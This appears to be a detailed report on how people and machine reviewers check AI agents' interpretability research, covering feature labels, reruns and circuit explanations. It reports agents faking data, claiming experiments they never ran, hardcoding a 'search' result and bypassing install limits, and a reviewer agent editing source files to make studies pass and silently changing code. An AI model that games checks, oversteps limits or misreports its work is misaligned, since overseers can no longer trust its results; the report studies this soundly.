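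The number of labels a reviewer needs to check hardly depends on the size of the SAE. Estimating label accuracy to within five points takes 354 labels for an SAE with 16,000 features and 361 for one with 131,072. Spot checks save the most effort on large SAEs, because an agent can label eight times as many features without adding noticeably to the reviewer's work. But estimating accuracy separately for four types of feature, each to within five points, could take up to four times as long.

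These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer misses half of them, a clean run of 59 labels supports only the claim that the true failure rate is below 10%. Checking more labels in the same way doesn't make the reviewer miss a smaller share of failures, so it can be better to check fewer labels more carefully.

Checking a sample of labels shows how reliable they are on average but gives little information about any particular label. If 38% of labels fail, an unchecked label has a 62% chance of meeting the criteria. If an explanation depends on five unchecked labels and their failures are independent, the chance that all five meet the criteria is about 9%. Anyone who relies on a particular label therefore has to check it, and choosing which labels to check is a separate problem.

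### Paying a crowd to check

Paid raters can make human checks much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare descriptions of vision neurons. In each task, a rater saw a description and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept described. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation across all 50,000 images in the dataset. Unlike a check of the strongest activations, this method penalises descriptions that are too broad.

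Rating every image three times would cost about $600 per description. The researchers estimated that comparing 1,000 descriptions with random sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000. They spent $2,160, or $2.16 per description, by choosing the images more carefully and combining the ratings in a better way. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave figures of $108,000 and $720. Between the two versions, the raters' estimated error rate rose from 13% to 23%, and the number of ratings per description from 180 to 540.

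The saving is in money more than in human time. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a task takes about 15 seconds and each description needed 36 tasks, so raters spent about nine minutes per description. An expert's five-minute check would cost $4.50 at $54 an hour, the rate that OpenAI's study of professional work implies.

#### Choosing which images to show

The correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept is

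ρ = (1/N) Σ aᵢcᵢ

where N is the number of images, aᵢ is the activation on image i, and cᵢ records whether the concept is present. Both are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of aᵢcᵢ over a random sample of images estimates ρ, but this works badly for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will miss all of them about 84% of the time.

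Importance sampling draws the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. If image i has probability qᵢ of being drawn, the researchers multiply its contribution by 1/(Nqᵢ). The expected value is then

Σ qᵢ × aᵢcᵢ/(Nqᵢ) = (1/N) Σ aᵢcᵢ = ρ

so the estimate is right on average for any choice of qᵢ that gives every image some chance. An image that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as before counts one-hundredth as much.

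The best choice of qᵢ is the one that makes the estimate vary least. The variance of a single draw is

Σ (aᵢcᵢ)²/(N²qᵢ) − ρ²

and only the first term depends on qᵢ. That term is the average square of the weighted contributions, which can't be smaller than the square of their average size. The two are equal when every weighted contribution has the same size, which happens when qᵢ is proportional to |aᵢcᵢ|. Raters should therefore mostly see the images that contribute most to the correlation.

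Nobody knows cᵢ before the raters have looked, so the researchers used estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They also drew a fifth of the images uniformly at random, which keeps any image's weight from exceeding 5 even if SigLIP is badly wrong about it. The method needed about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy, but its performance depended on how well SigLIP detected the concept. The average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% where SigLIP was almost perfect, and stayed at about 27% where it was close to chance.

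#### Combining unreliable ratings

When three raters disagree about an image, the obvious solution is to go with the majority. But if the concept is rare, two mistaken raters can be more likely than one. The researchers used Bayes' rule to take this into account. Let β be the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the image, and η the probability that a rater makes a mistake. If k of m raters say yes, and they make mistakes independently, the odds that the concept is present are

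β/(1 − β) × ((1 − η)/η)^(2k − m)

because each yes multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η and each no divides them by the same amount. With the study's values of β = 0.05 and η = 0.23, two votes out of three give a probability of only 15%, where a majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Three out of three give 66%.

SigLIP can supply a starting probability that each image contains the concept. If that probability is 50%, two votes out of three raise it to 77%. Combining ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. But a result that uses SigLIP is partly a machine's judgement, and the human ratings may add less than their price suggests. SigLIP alone was as accurate as 800 ratings per description without its help. The researchers recommend relying on it entirely when the budget covers no more than 100 ratings.

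#### What lay raters cannot judge

The raters in the study disagreed a lot, even though each had completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.19 for neurons in one model and 0.27 for neurons in the other. In a separate test with clearer concepts, agreement was 0.40 among raters and 0.77 among three of the researchers. Some of the disagreement came from the descriptions, since one agent sometimes wrote only "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply.

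Better statistics can't supply knowledge the raters don't have. Most people can say whether a photo contains a lizard, but a language-model feature may respond to a type of programming error or a point of French grammar, and checking its label would require someone who knows the subject. The researchers warn that a crowd may therefore favour simple descriptions over more complex ones. Descriptions that combine several concepts also take more work to check, because raters have to judge each concept separately.

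The method also covers only what activates a neuron. Sorting images or texts is not enough to check a claim about what a feature does to the output, because that requires intervening on the model. Seven of the 19 failures that Parkhamchuk and Payne found were labels for output-centred features, so a crowd using this method could easily miss more than a third of the failures.

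## Reading and rerunning an agent's experiments

A feature label is a sentence or two, whereas a circuit study usually includes code, logs, figures and a written report. The report is the easiest of these to read, but a reviewer can find many errors only by comparing it with the others.

### Errors to expect

Goodfire's staff have names for three mistakes that their agents kept making. "Shortcutting" is cheating or making up data to get past an obstacle, and "eureka-ing" is mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. They use "p-hacking" loosely to mean presenting a weak or negative result as positive, for instance by building the write-up around the one input in 100 that worked. The company gave no error rates. It also has a commercial interest in such agents, since its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises one that plans and runs experiments.

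*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often mistakes like these occur. Eight agents each worked on the same 100 research questions, drawn from published work in seven scientific fields, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge then examined the code, logs, data and report from every run.

| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Overclaims and hides negative results | 78.1% |
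| Draws a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Describes a procedure that the code doesn't carry out | 72.1% |
| Makes a claim that can't be traced to any run | 60.5% |
| Reports a side effect of the pipeline as a finding | 52.4% |

Invented results were rarer and depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of their 100 runs, while the worst model did so in 36. The rates of the errors in the table varied much less between agents. A reviewer of a strong model's work should therefore spend less time looking for invented results and more time checking whether the code did what the report describes.

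These rates come from science in general, and they depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the errors the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked about 15% of the errors it reported.

The same mismatch between report and code also occurs in interpretability. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes an agent that claimed to have run ablations (tests that remove a component) when its code showed it hadn't. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described a study of the Mary-and-John task in which the agent wrote a "validation" step that only checked whether a component's name was on a list. The step never ran the model, so it couldn't show whether the component mattered.

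Agents sometimes report negative results that their experiments are too weak to support. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to work on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented these negative results as substantive findings. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers. When an agent reports that an attention head has no effect, a reviewer should check whether the experiment was large enough to detect one.

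### What the agent should hand over

Goodfire's main advice is to have agents work in notebooks. A notebook is a document made up of cells of code or text. The output of each code cell appears directly below it, so a reviewer who doubts a number can read the code just above it.

When an agent uses ordinary scripts, the reviewer first has to work out which file produced a reported number. Goodfire found that agents tended to save a new version of a script instead of editing the existing one, which left folders full of near-duplicates with names like run_analysis_new.py and run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. Goodfire's agent now creates one notebook per task, with a timestamp and a descriptive title. Nobody appears to have measured how much review time this saves.

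Notebooks also save the agent time. A loaded model stays in memory, so the agent can fix a small error by rerunning one cell instead of the whole program. But the agent can run cells in any order, and variables stay in memory after the agent deletes the code that created them, so a notebook can display results that its current code would not produce. The reviewer can check for this by restarting the notebook and running it from top to bottom.

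The software may also differ from what the reviewer expects. At Goodfire, some agents that weren't allowed to install packages in the usual way installed them through the notebook instead.

Bai, Holtzman and Tan want agents to hand over a plan that records how the hypothesis and method changed, the code, a walkthrough of how to run it, and a report. They also want the record to include attempts that led nowhere. People usually leave these out of research write-ups, but a reviewer needs them to judge how impressive the final result is. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an agent that tries ten such methods has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the report covers only the method that passed, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent tried one method or ten.

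*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found this kind of selection in two open-source systems that do research and write papers about it. Both chose which experiments to report partly by scores on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak.

Luo and colleagues also tested how much logs and code help a reviewer. A language model judging whether a piece of automated research contained a flaw was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Fei and colleagues saw a similar improvement. A judge that read only the transcript of a run found 64% of the errors that experts had marked, while a judge that could examine all the files found 81%. The second judge also followed a detailed rubric and worked through the files step by step, so access to the files may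 not explain the whole difference.

### Critic agents

Goodfire's staff found that human checking limited how many experiments they could use, so they had other agents criticise the work first. They describe critics that review an experiment after it ends, critics that watch it and step in when the agent tries a shortcut, and critics that answer a researcher's questions about a session still running. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a session with Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in its code. Using a different model makes sense because it may not make the same mistakes. Goodfire gives no figures for how many errors the critics catch or how often they raise false alarms.

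Criticism is of limited use if the agent doesn't act on it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent their papers for AI review dozens of times, and their own reviewer never accepted one. The AI reviewer raised many of the problems that the human graders later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical problem in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

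A human reviewer can read the agent's self-criticism before the report. It often lists the study's problems and takes minutes to read. Fei and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which the software rejects a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. That would work only for problems the agent has noticed. If the agent never considers a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing for the software to compare with the first.

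### How people and a machine reviewed the same studies

The most detailed evidence on reviewing interpretability research comes from Bai and colleagues. They had both people and MechEvalAgent, their machine reviewer, check the same 30 research outputs with the same checklist.

Agents equipped with Goodfire's notebook tool produced 20 of the 30 outputs. Ten of these were replications of known results, such as the Mary-and-John circuit or the method a small model uses to add numbers, and ten were studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or recognises misspelled words. The remaining ten outputs were code repositories from human researchers' published work.

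The checklist has 23 yes-or-no checks in three groups:

- **Coherence** covers whether the code follows the plan and the conclusions match the results. It also asks whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the author justified the main choices, and whether the report gives error bars or significance tests. For agents' work, it includes whether the agent followed its instructions.
- **Reproducibility** covers whether the code runs and computes what it is supposed to, and whether someone can rebuild the experiment without the report and get numbers within 5% of the originals.
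- **Generalisability** covers whether the finding holds in at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out the machine reviews, three times for each output.

Overall, agents' work passed about the same share of the machine's checks as people's work did: 75.0% for the replications, 75.7% for the open questions and 78.9% for the human repositories. But none of the 20 agent studies gave error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for its main results, while six of the ten human repositories did. This omission is easy to spot, and it is serious because a reader can't tell a small effect from noise without some measure of uncertainty.

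Some of the other failures were harmless. A block of code that crashed counted as a failure even if the agent fixed the problem in the next block, and 73% of the outputs failed this check. Counting such cases as rejections would make the research look much worse than it was.

### Two cases in detail

In the replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the agent measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It then compared the circuit with the full model:

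retention = 100% × (circuit's average difference) / (full model's average difference)

A circuit that favours the right name as strongly as the full model does scores 100%, and one that favours neither name scores 0%. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. For example, if the full model favoured Mary by 4 points, the circuit would favour John by about 0.17. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis, perhaps because it remembered the published circuit from its training data.

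MechEvalAgent gave the −4.2% as its reason for failing the study. The human reviewer wrote that the result was not sufficiently justified, which is correct but less useful to someone who has to fix the study.

This one contradiction made the study fail three checks: whether the conclusion matched the results, whether the effect was large enough, and whether the agent had justified its conclusion. The number of failed checks can therefore exceed the number of separate mistakes. The study passed the check on following its plan because the agent had carried out all five planned steps.

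The error in the acronym study was less visible. The study scored its circuit on only 20 examples because its code used `examples[:20]`, which in Python selects the first 20 items in a list. MechEvalAgent's replication on the full dataset produced a score that differed from the reported one by more than 8%. MechEvalAgent found a discrepancy in all three of its reviews, but the human reviewer reported no problem.

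Those few characters are easy to overlook in a long notebook, and nothing in the result looked suspicious. MechEvalAgent flagged only the mismatch in the scores, and the researchers traced it to the code themselves. Such omissions are probably not rare, since both systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes used only part of a dataset, or made up their own data, without mentioning it in the paper.

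### What each reviewer caught

Bai and colleagues' paper gives two sets of counts that don't match. According to its text, the machine found 67 of the 87 failures that people identified, plus 51 that they missed. Its charts give the average number of failures per output, and multiplying those averages by 30 produces these totals:

| | Found by both | Only by people | Only by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
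| Coherence | 35 | 6 | 12 |
| Reproducibility | 33 | 9 | 52 |
| Generalisability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 69 | 17 | 68 |

On these figures, the machine alone found 68 failures. The abstract also says 51, which is the difference between the machine's total of 137 and the people's total of 86. The researchers may have reported this difference instead of the number of failures that only the machine found. That wouldn't explain why the text says people alone found 20 failures when the charts imply 17.

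By either count, people missed a lot. In the charts, they found 69 of the machine's 137 failures, or 50%, and the machine found 69 of their 86, or 80%. If every failure was real and the two reviewers found failures independently, these overlaps would also give an estimate of the total:

86 × 137 / 69 ≈ 171

People and the machine together found 154, so about 17 would have escaped both.

Neither assumption is quite right. Some of the failures the machine reported were disputable, especially those for redundant code. The machine flagged code that an agent had copied to run on different inputs, and people usually did not, so they agreed on this check in only 30% to 40% of outputs and disagreed in at least 18. If 18 of the failures that only the machine found were of this kind, people caught 58% of the rest. But people and the machine are both likely to find obvious errors and miss subtle ones,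 so both may have missed more than 17 errors.

Most of the failures that only MechEvalAgent found concerned reproducibility, where running a lot of code helps. But it also examined some results more closely than people did. In a study of how models recognise unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the circuit the research agent reported had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. The human reviewer noted only that the justification was insufficient.

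People did better in some cases that depended on knowing what a number referred to. In a study of instructions in several languages, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as though it covered the whole task. A human reviewer noticed that the value came from translation alone.

People also made mistakes. They criticised one agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code shows that the agent would switch only if the first model failed to load.

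### What running the code adds

Bai and colleagues also compared people's verdicts with those of weaker versions of the machine reviewer. One version could read only the report, and another could read everything but could not run anything.

| What the machine reviewer could do | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Read everything, run nothing | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
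| Read everything and run code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Reading the report was nearly enough to judge coherence. On the other two groups of checks, the reviewers that couldn't run code agreed with people much less often, mainly because they gave failing marks to too much of the work. The reviewer that could read code but not run it failed 87% to 90% of outputs on the generalisability checks, compared with 3% to 10% for the full version. It couldn't test a finding on a new model, and treated the lack of evidence as a failure.

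On two checks, the reviewer with only the report erred in the opposite direction and failed no outputs. The full reviewer failed 67% of outputs on whether the code correctly performed the computation it described, and 23% on whether it followed the plan. A person who reads only the report would probably have the same difficulty, though the study didn't test this.

### How far to trust the machine reviewer

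The machine reviewer tended to avoid negative feedback. It tended to choose a pass where the checklist was ambiguous, and it sometimes played down evidence against a study. In early tests it even edited the source files so that a study would pass, which its instructions forbade. Stricter instructions almost eliminated the edits and the playing down of evidence, but the reviewer still didn't always follow instructions. When it was supposed to run an exact copy of the code, it sometimes ran only selected functions or changed the copy without saying so.

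A safer arrangement is to give the machine reviewer a read-only copy of the study and keep the original somewhere it can't reach. A person can then compare the code the machine ran with the code the agent submitted.

The machine still marked more checks as failed than people did, so it wasn't lenient overall. Its agreement with people rose to 89.4% when Bai and colleagues ran the review three times and counted a failure only if at least two of the reviews agreed on it. They suggest having a person look only at the checks on which the three reviews disagree, which would take much less time than looking at all of them.

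Agreement with people is an imperfect measure, though. If two reviewers each passed 75% of checks at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time, since

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

An agreement rate of 80% is well above this, but closer to chance than it seems. Only one person reviewed each output, so there is no measure of how often two reviewers would have agreed.

Another reason for caution is that the human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, who knew the checklist well and had an interest in the system's success. They rated the machine's explanations above 4 out of 5 on every check, but rated only the first of its three reviews. Most of the studies also involved small models and familiar problems. A study of a large model would be harder to rerun, and its reviewers would often have no published answer to compare it with.

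### Rerunning and replicating in practice

To rerun an experiment, the reviewer installs the same software, runs the agent's code from the beginning in a fresh session, and compares every number in the report with the new output. This should need little human attention, because a program can make most of the comparisons. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends using an ordinary script instead of an AI agent for such tests, since a script applies the same test every time. It also warns that agents sometimes change verified data. A reviewer can detect such changes by saving a checksum of each data file (a short code that changes if the file does) and checking that the file still matches it before accepting the final results.

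A successful rerun can be misleading. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent had to search for the best design for a quantum error-correction task. It submitted a program that could run a real search but by default skipped it and returned an answer stored in the code. Rerunning the program would reproduce the result. To catch this, a reviewer would have to notice that the search had not run, or wonder why a long search had finished almost immediately.

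Replication would probably have exposed the stored answer, because whoever rebuilt the experiment would have had to run the search. To replicate a study, MechEvalAgent opened a new session with the plan and code walkthrough but without the report, so that it couldn't copy the reported conclusions. It then checked whether the rebuilt experiment had relied on outside sources or on information that wasn't in the study's files. A separate agent compared the new results with the originals.

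The replications' numbers differed from the originals by more than 5% for 37% of outputs, but their conclusions differed for only 3%, or one output in 30. Replication was therefore most useful for finding undisclosed choices, like the 20 acronym examples. However, an experiment that samples prompts at random can also vary by more than 5% without any mistake, so somebody has to find out which explanation applies. Repeating the replication a few times helps, because a difference that is always in the same direction is less likely to be noise.

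Replication works best when whoever does it has different weaknesses from the original agent. Goodfire suggests giving the same question to several agents and treating agreement between them as a form of replication. This takes no human time until the agents finish. But Fei and colleagues found that all eight of their agents took the same methodological shortcuts at similar rates, even though they ran on models from several companies. Agreement among four agents is better evidence than one agent's result, but much weaker than four independent confirmations.

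A reasonable order is to read the agent's own list of problems, compare the report with the code, rerun everything, and then replicate only the most important result. The early steps take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, replicating the Mary-and-John study has little value after reading that its circuit scored −4.2%.

### How long the reviews took

The best available measurements of review time for interpretability research come from Bai and colleagues, who timed the human reviews. Reviewers went through the full checklist for each output, which included reproducing the results and testing whether they generalised.

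| | Average human review time |
|---|---|
| Agents' replications | 1.0 hour |
| Agents' studies of open questions | 2.3 hours |
| Human repositories | 3.35 hours |
| All 30 outputs | 2.2 hours |

MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's study and about an hour for a human repository.

Reviewers spent the longest on human repositories because these had more code and more complicated documentation, and reviewers had to work out the goals and methods from the accompanying papers. Agents had to produce their work in a standard format, which probably made it quicker to check. The figure for open questions is the most relevant to new findings, since a reviewer checking a replication already knows roughly what the answer should be.

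The study didn't measure how long the replications would take by hand, so it can't show how much time the agents saved. Suppose a replication would take an eight-hour day by hand, as Gao and colleagues' analyses of simple circuits did, and each agent study takes an hour to set up and an hour to review. The agent would then save time if more than a quarter of its studies passed. But the eight-hour figure comes from different circuits and researchers.

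A thorough review may also take longer than 2.3 hours. The overlap with the machine suggests that a person catches roughly half of the problems in 2.2 hours. If so, catching 90% would take about 7.3 hours under Lijo's search formula. A review that long would still be worthwhile for a study that takes 40 hours by hand, but not for one that takes a day.

Other researchers describe much longer reviews but did not time them. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading open-ended research in depth takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* estimates that validating thousands of lines of AI-written code can take days or weeks, because a developer has to be convinced that the code is accurate and sustainable.

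Much of an agent's experimental code doesn't have to meet that second requirement. Goodfire's staff distinguish between software that nobody on the team understands, which makes all later changes harder, and unreviewed experiments, which don't stop researchers from continuing related work. A team can safely leave an unpromising experiment unchecked, and a reviewer who checks a promising one needs to understand only the code that affects its conclusion. But if other researchers plan to reuse the code, the longer estimates become more realistic.

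## Testing explanations of circuits

A circuit explanation takes longer to check than a feature label because it contains separate claims about what each component does and about how the components work together. Reviewers can use much the same tests on thousands of feature labels, but the right test for a component depends on the role the agent says it plays.

### Why circuits take more checking than labels

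In the Mary-and-John circuit, name-mover heads are supposed to copy names to the output. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the model's internal representation of each name through a head's output weights and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was there more than 95% of the time for all three name-mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test would not work for the S-inhibition heads, because they act on other heads' attention. The researchers had to test those by changing the signal passing between the heads and measuring where the name movers attended afterwards.

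Even the simplest causal test, removing one head and measuring the effect, can go wrong without any visible sign. GPT-2 computes the outputs of a layer's heads separately and then mixes them. Code that sets part of the result to zero after the mixing removes a little of every head instead of all of one, and rerunning that code would not reveal the mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of only 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads.

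Removing one component can also cause others to compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for individual heads across model sizes and families.

A circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, shows how misleading it can be to remove components one at a time. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) worked out the roles of ten of its components by hand in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* One head carries the third number to the position where the model answers. Removing it cut accuracy from 100% to 74.7%. Removing only a second head cut accuracy to 98.0%, and removing only a third made no difference. But removing the first and second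 heads together cut accuracy to 41.4%, and removing all three cut it to 12.1%.

A reviewer who removed one component at a time would probably have dismissed the second and third heads. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three. A program can test all of these combinations, but someone must still interpret the results.

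How much this matters varies by model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models answering questions about images that contradict what the models have learned. In one model, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, removing any single head would not have been enough. In another model the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

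Removal can also lead a reviewer to misdescribe a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a signal by degrees and measured how much each later component then helped the model reach its answer. For most components the contribution followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose that own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the answer, but it contributes +0.5 once the signal is gone. A reviewer who measured it only after the removal would call it a backup that switches on in an emergency, when it had been responding in the same way all along. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed such a line, and all seven had a negative slope. Measuring at several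 strengths would reveal this, at the cost of more tests per component.

A component's role may also hold for only some inputs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the circuit for the Mary-and-John task one prompt at a time. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three tasks and concludes that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in unlimited ways. A component's role can also depend on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in a prompt the same and changed only the question, which in one model more than doubled one head's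 influence on a later head.

The list of components is more stable than their roles, at least when researchers always use the same method to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for a task typically reused 78% to 89% of their components from one input to the next. But when two discovery methods were used to find the same circuit, only 23% of the components found by either method were found by both. The circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both gave their agents the list of components at the start, so their results don't cover mistakes in the list.

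### Comparing agents with published answers

Comparing an agent's explanation with one that researchers have published seems to avoid most of this work. Haklay and colleagues had their agent explain six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components each. The agent analysed every circuit three times and made 6,382 tool calls in total, or about 14 per component in each run. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit, which took no human time.

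Reading the agent's experiments would take much longer. Assuming one minute per tool call, a person would need more than four hours to read the experiments on the 18 heads that Haklay and colleagues included from the Mary-and-John circuit. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers spent an average of 2.3 hours on an agent's whole study of an open question.

The comparison is easier to pass than it looks because GPT-5 had at most seven descriptions to choose from. For one circuit it had only two, so random matching would have been right half the time.

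#### Published answers can be wrong or partial

Some disagreements were due to problems with the published answers. Prompted by the agent's results, the researchers tested the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues found a larger problem in a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box. The original study had listed 40 heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time. One head attended most to it in 17% of examples, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66%. Each prompt mentions several objects, so even some of the weaker heads may be doing better than chance. The group may also work as described when its outputs are added together. But an agent that accurately described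 one of the weaker heads could lose marks.

Even the Mary-and-John circuit is incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared it with the full model, GPT-2 small, separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. In the final test set, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 prompts, about 0.9%. A circuit that reproduced none of those mistakes could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time, so an average score had hidden the problem. Adding 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement on the correct answers.

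*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. An agent that disagrees with a published explanation might therefore have found another valid one.

#### Memorised circuits

An agent can also match a published answer because the answer was in its model's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, to describe the Mary-and-John circuit without web access or experiments. It listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and gave each group the right role, with two extra entries. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately.

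A reviewer would have had trouble noticing this from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the original study's terms, and they still contained mistakes. On the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but guessed a procedure much like the published one. Good guesses are likely when researchers have studied only a few simple tasks.

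To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them. They shuffled each result at random and gave the agent a mixture,

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

where α = 0 leaves the result intact and α = 1 replaces it completely. If the agent were reciting from memory, more noise would make little difference.

Accuracy fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so memory can't account for all of the agent's performance. Accuracy hardly changed below that level, but the reason is unclear. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, the right name keeps 24% and the shuffle moves 56% to another token. If each prompt is shuffled separately, that other token varies between prompts while the right name always keeps its 24%, so an agent that compares ten prompts could still find the pattern.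 The agent could also be using memory to supply what the shuffle obscures, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

#### The same answer from different methods

Comparing an agent's conclusions with published ones also doesn't show how the agent reached them. For one name-mover head, the agent wrote new prompts about companies instead of people and concluded that the head responds only to human names. The published description doesn't mention this limit, so an explanation that includes it could still match the published role, whether or not the limit is real. The comparison also doesn't count the agent's follow-up experiments, which a single pass can't run.

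### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a published answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They use this test to check whether an agent has grouped heads correctly.

A head's output at position i is

Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O

where x_j is the activation vector at position j and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine the attention shares. The head therefore has two parts that researchers can swap separately: W_Q and W_K determine where it looks (the KQ circuit), and W_V and W_O determine what it passes on (the OV circuit).

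After each swap, the researchers compare the model's predictions for the next token with its original predictions. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when the predictions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have nothing in common. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of its square root over the two kinds of swap:

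dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

For example, if the model gives Mary 90% and John 10%, and a swap makes the two names equally likely, the square root of the divergence is about 0.38.

The researchers measured these distances on 40 prompts per task and used them to score each grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

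(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the head is much more like its own group than any other, and negative if another group suits it better. The average scores for five of the circuits were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
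| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups scored better than random but usually worse than the experts'. Its best run beat the experts on three circuits, although picking the best of 15 groupings favours the agent. The experts' scores are low for a scale that goes up to 1. Their groups scored only 0.02 for the circuit that reports an object's colour, so either the published groups are not very distinct or the measure misses what their members have in common. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to be closer to the experts' groupings. On the Pythia circuit the two were almost unrelated, perhaps partly because four of its seven published groups contain only one head.

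The method uses computing time instead of human time. The GPT-2 circuit has 18 heads, which form 153 pairs, so testing two kinds of swap for each pair on 40 prompts takes 12,240 runs of a small model. The largest circuit has 64 heads and takes 161,280 runs of a model with seven billion parameters.

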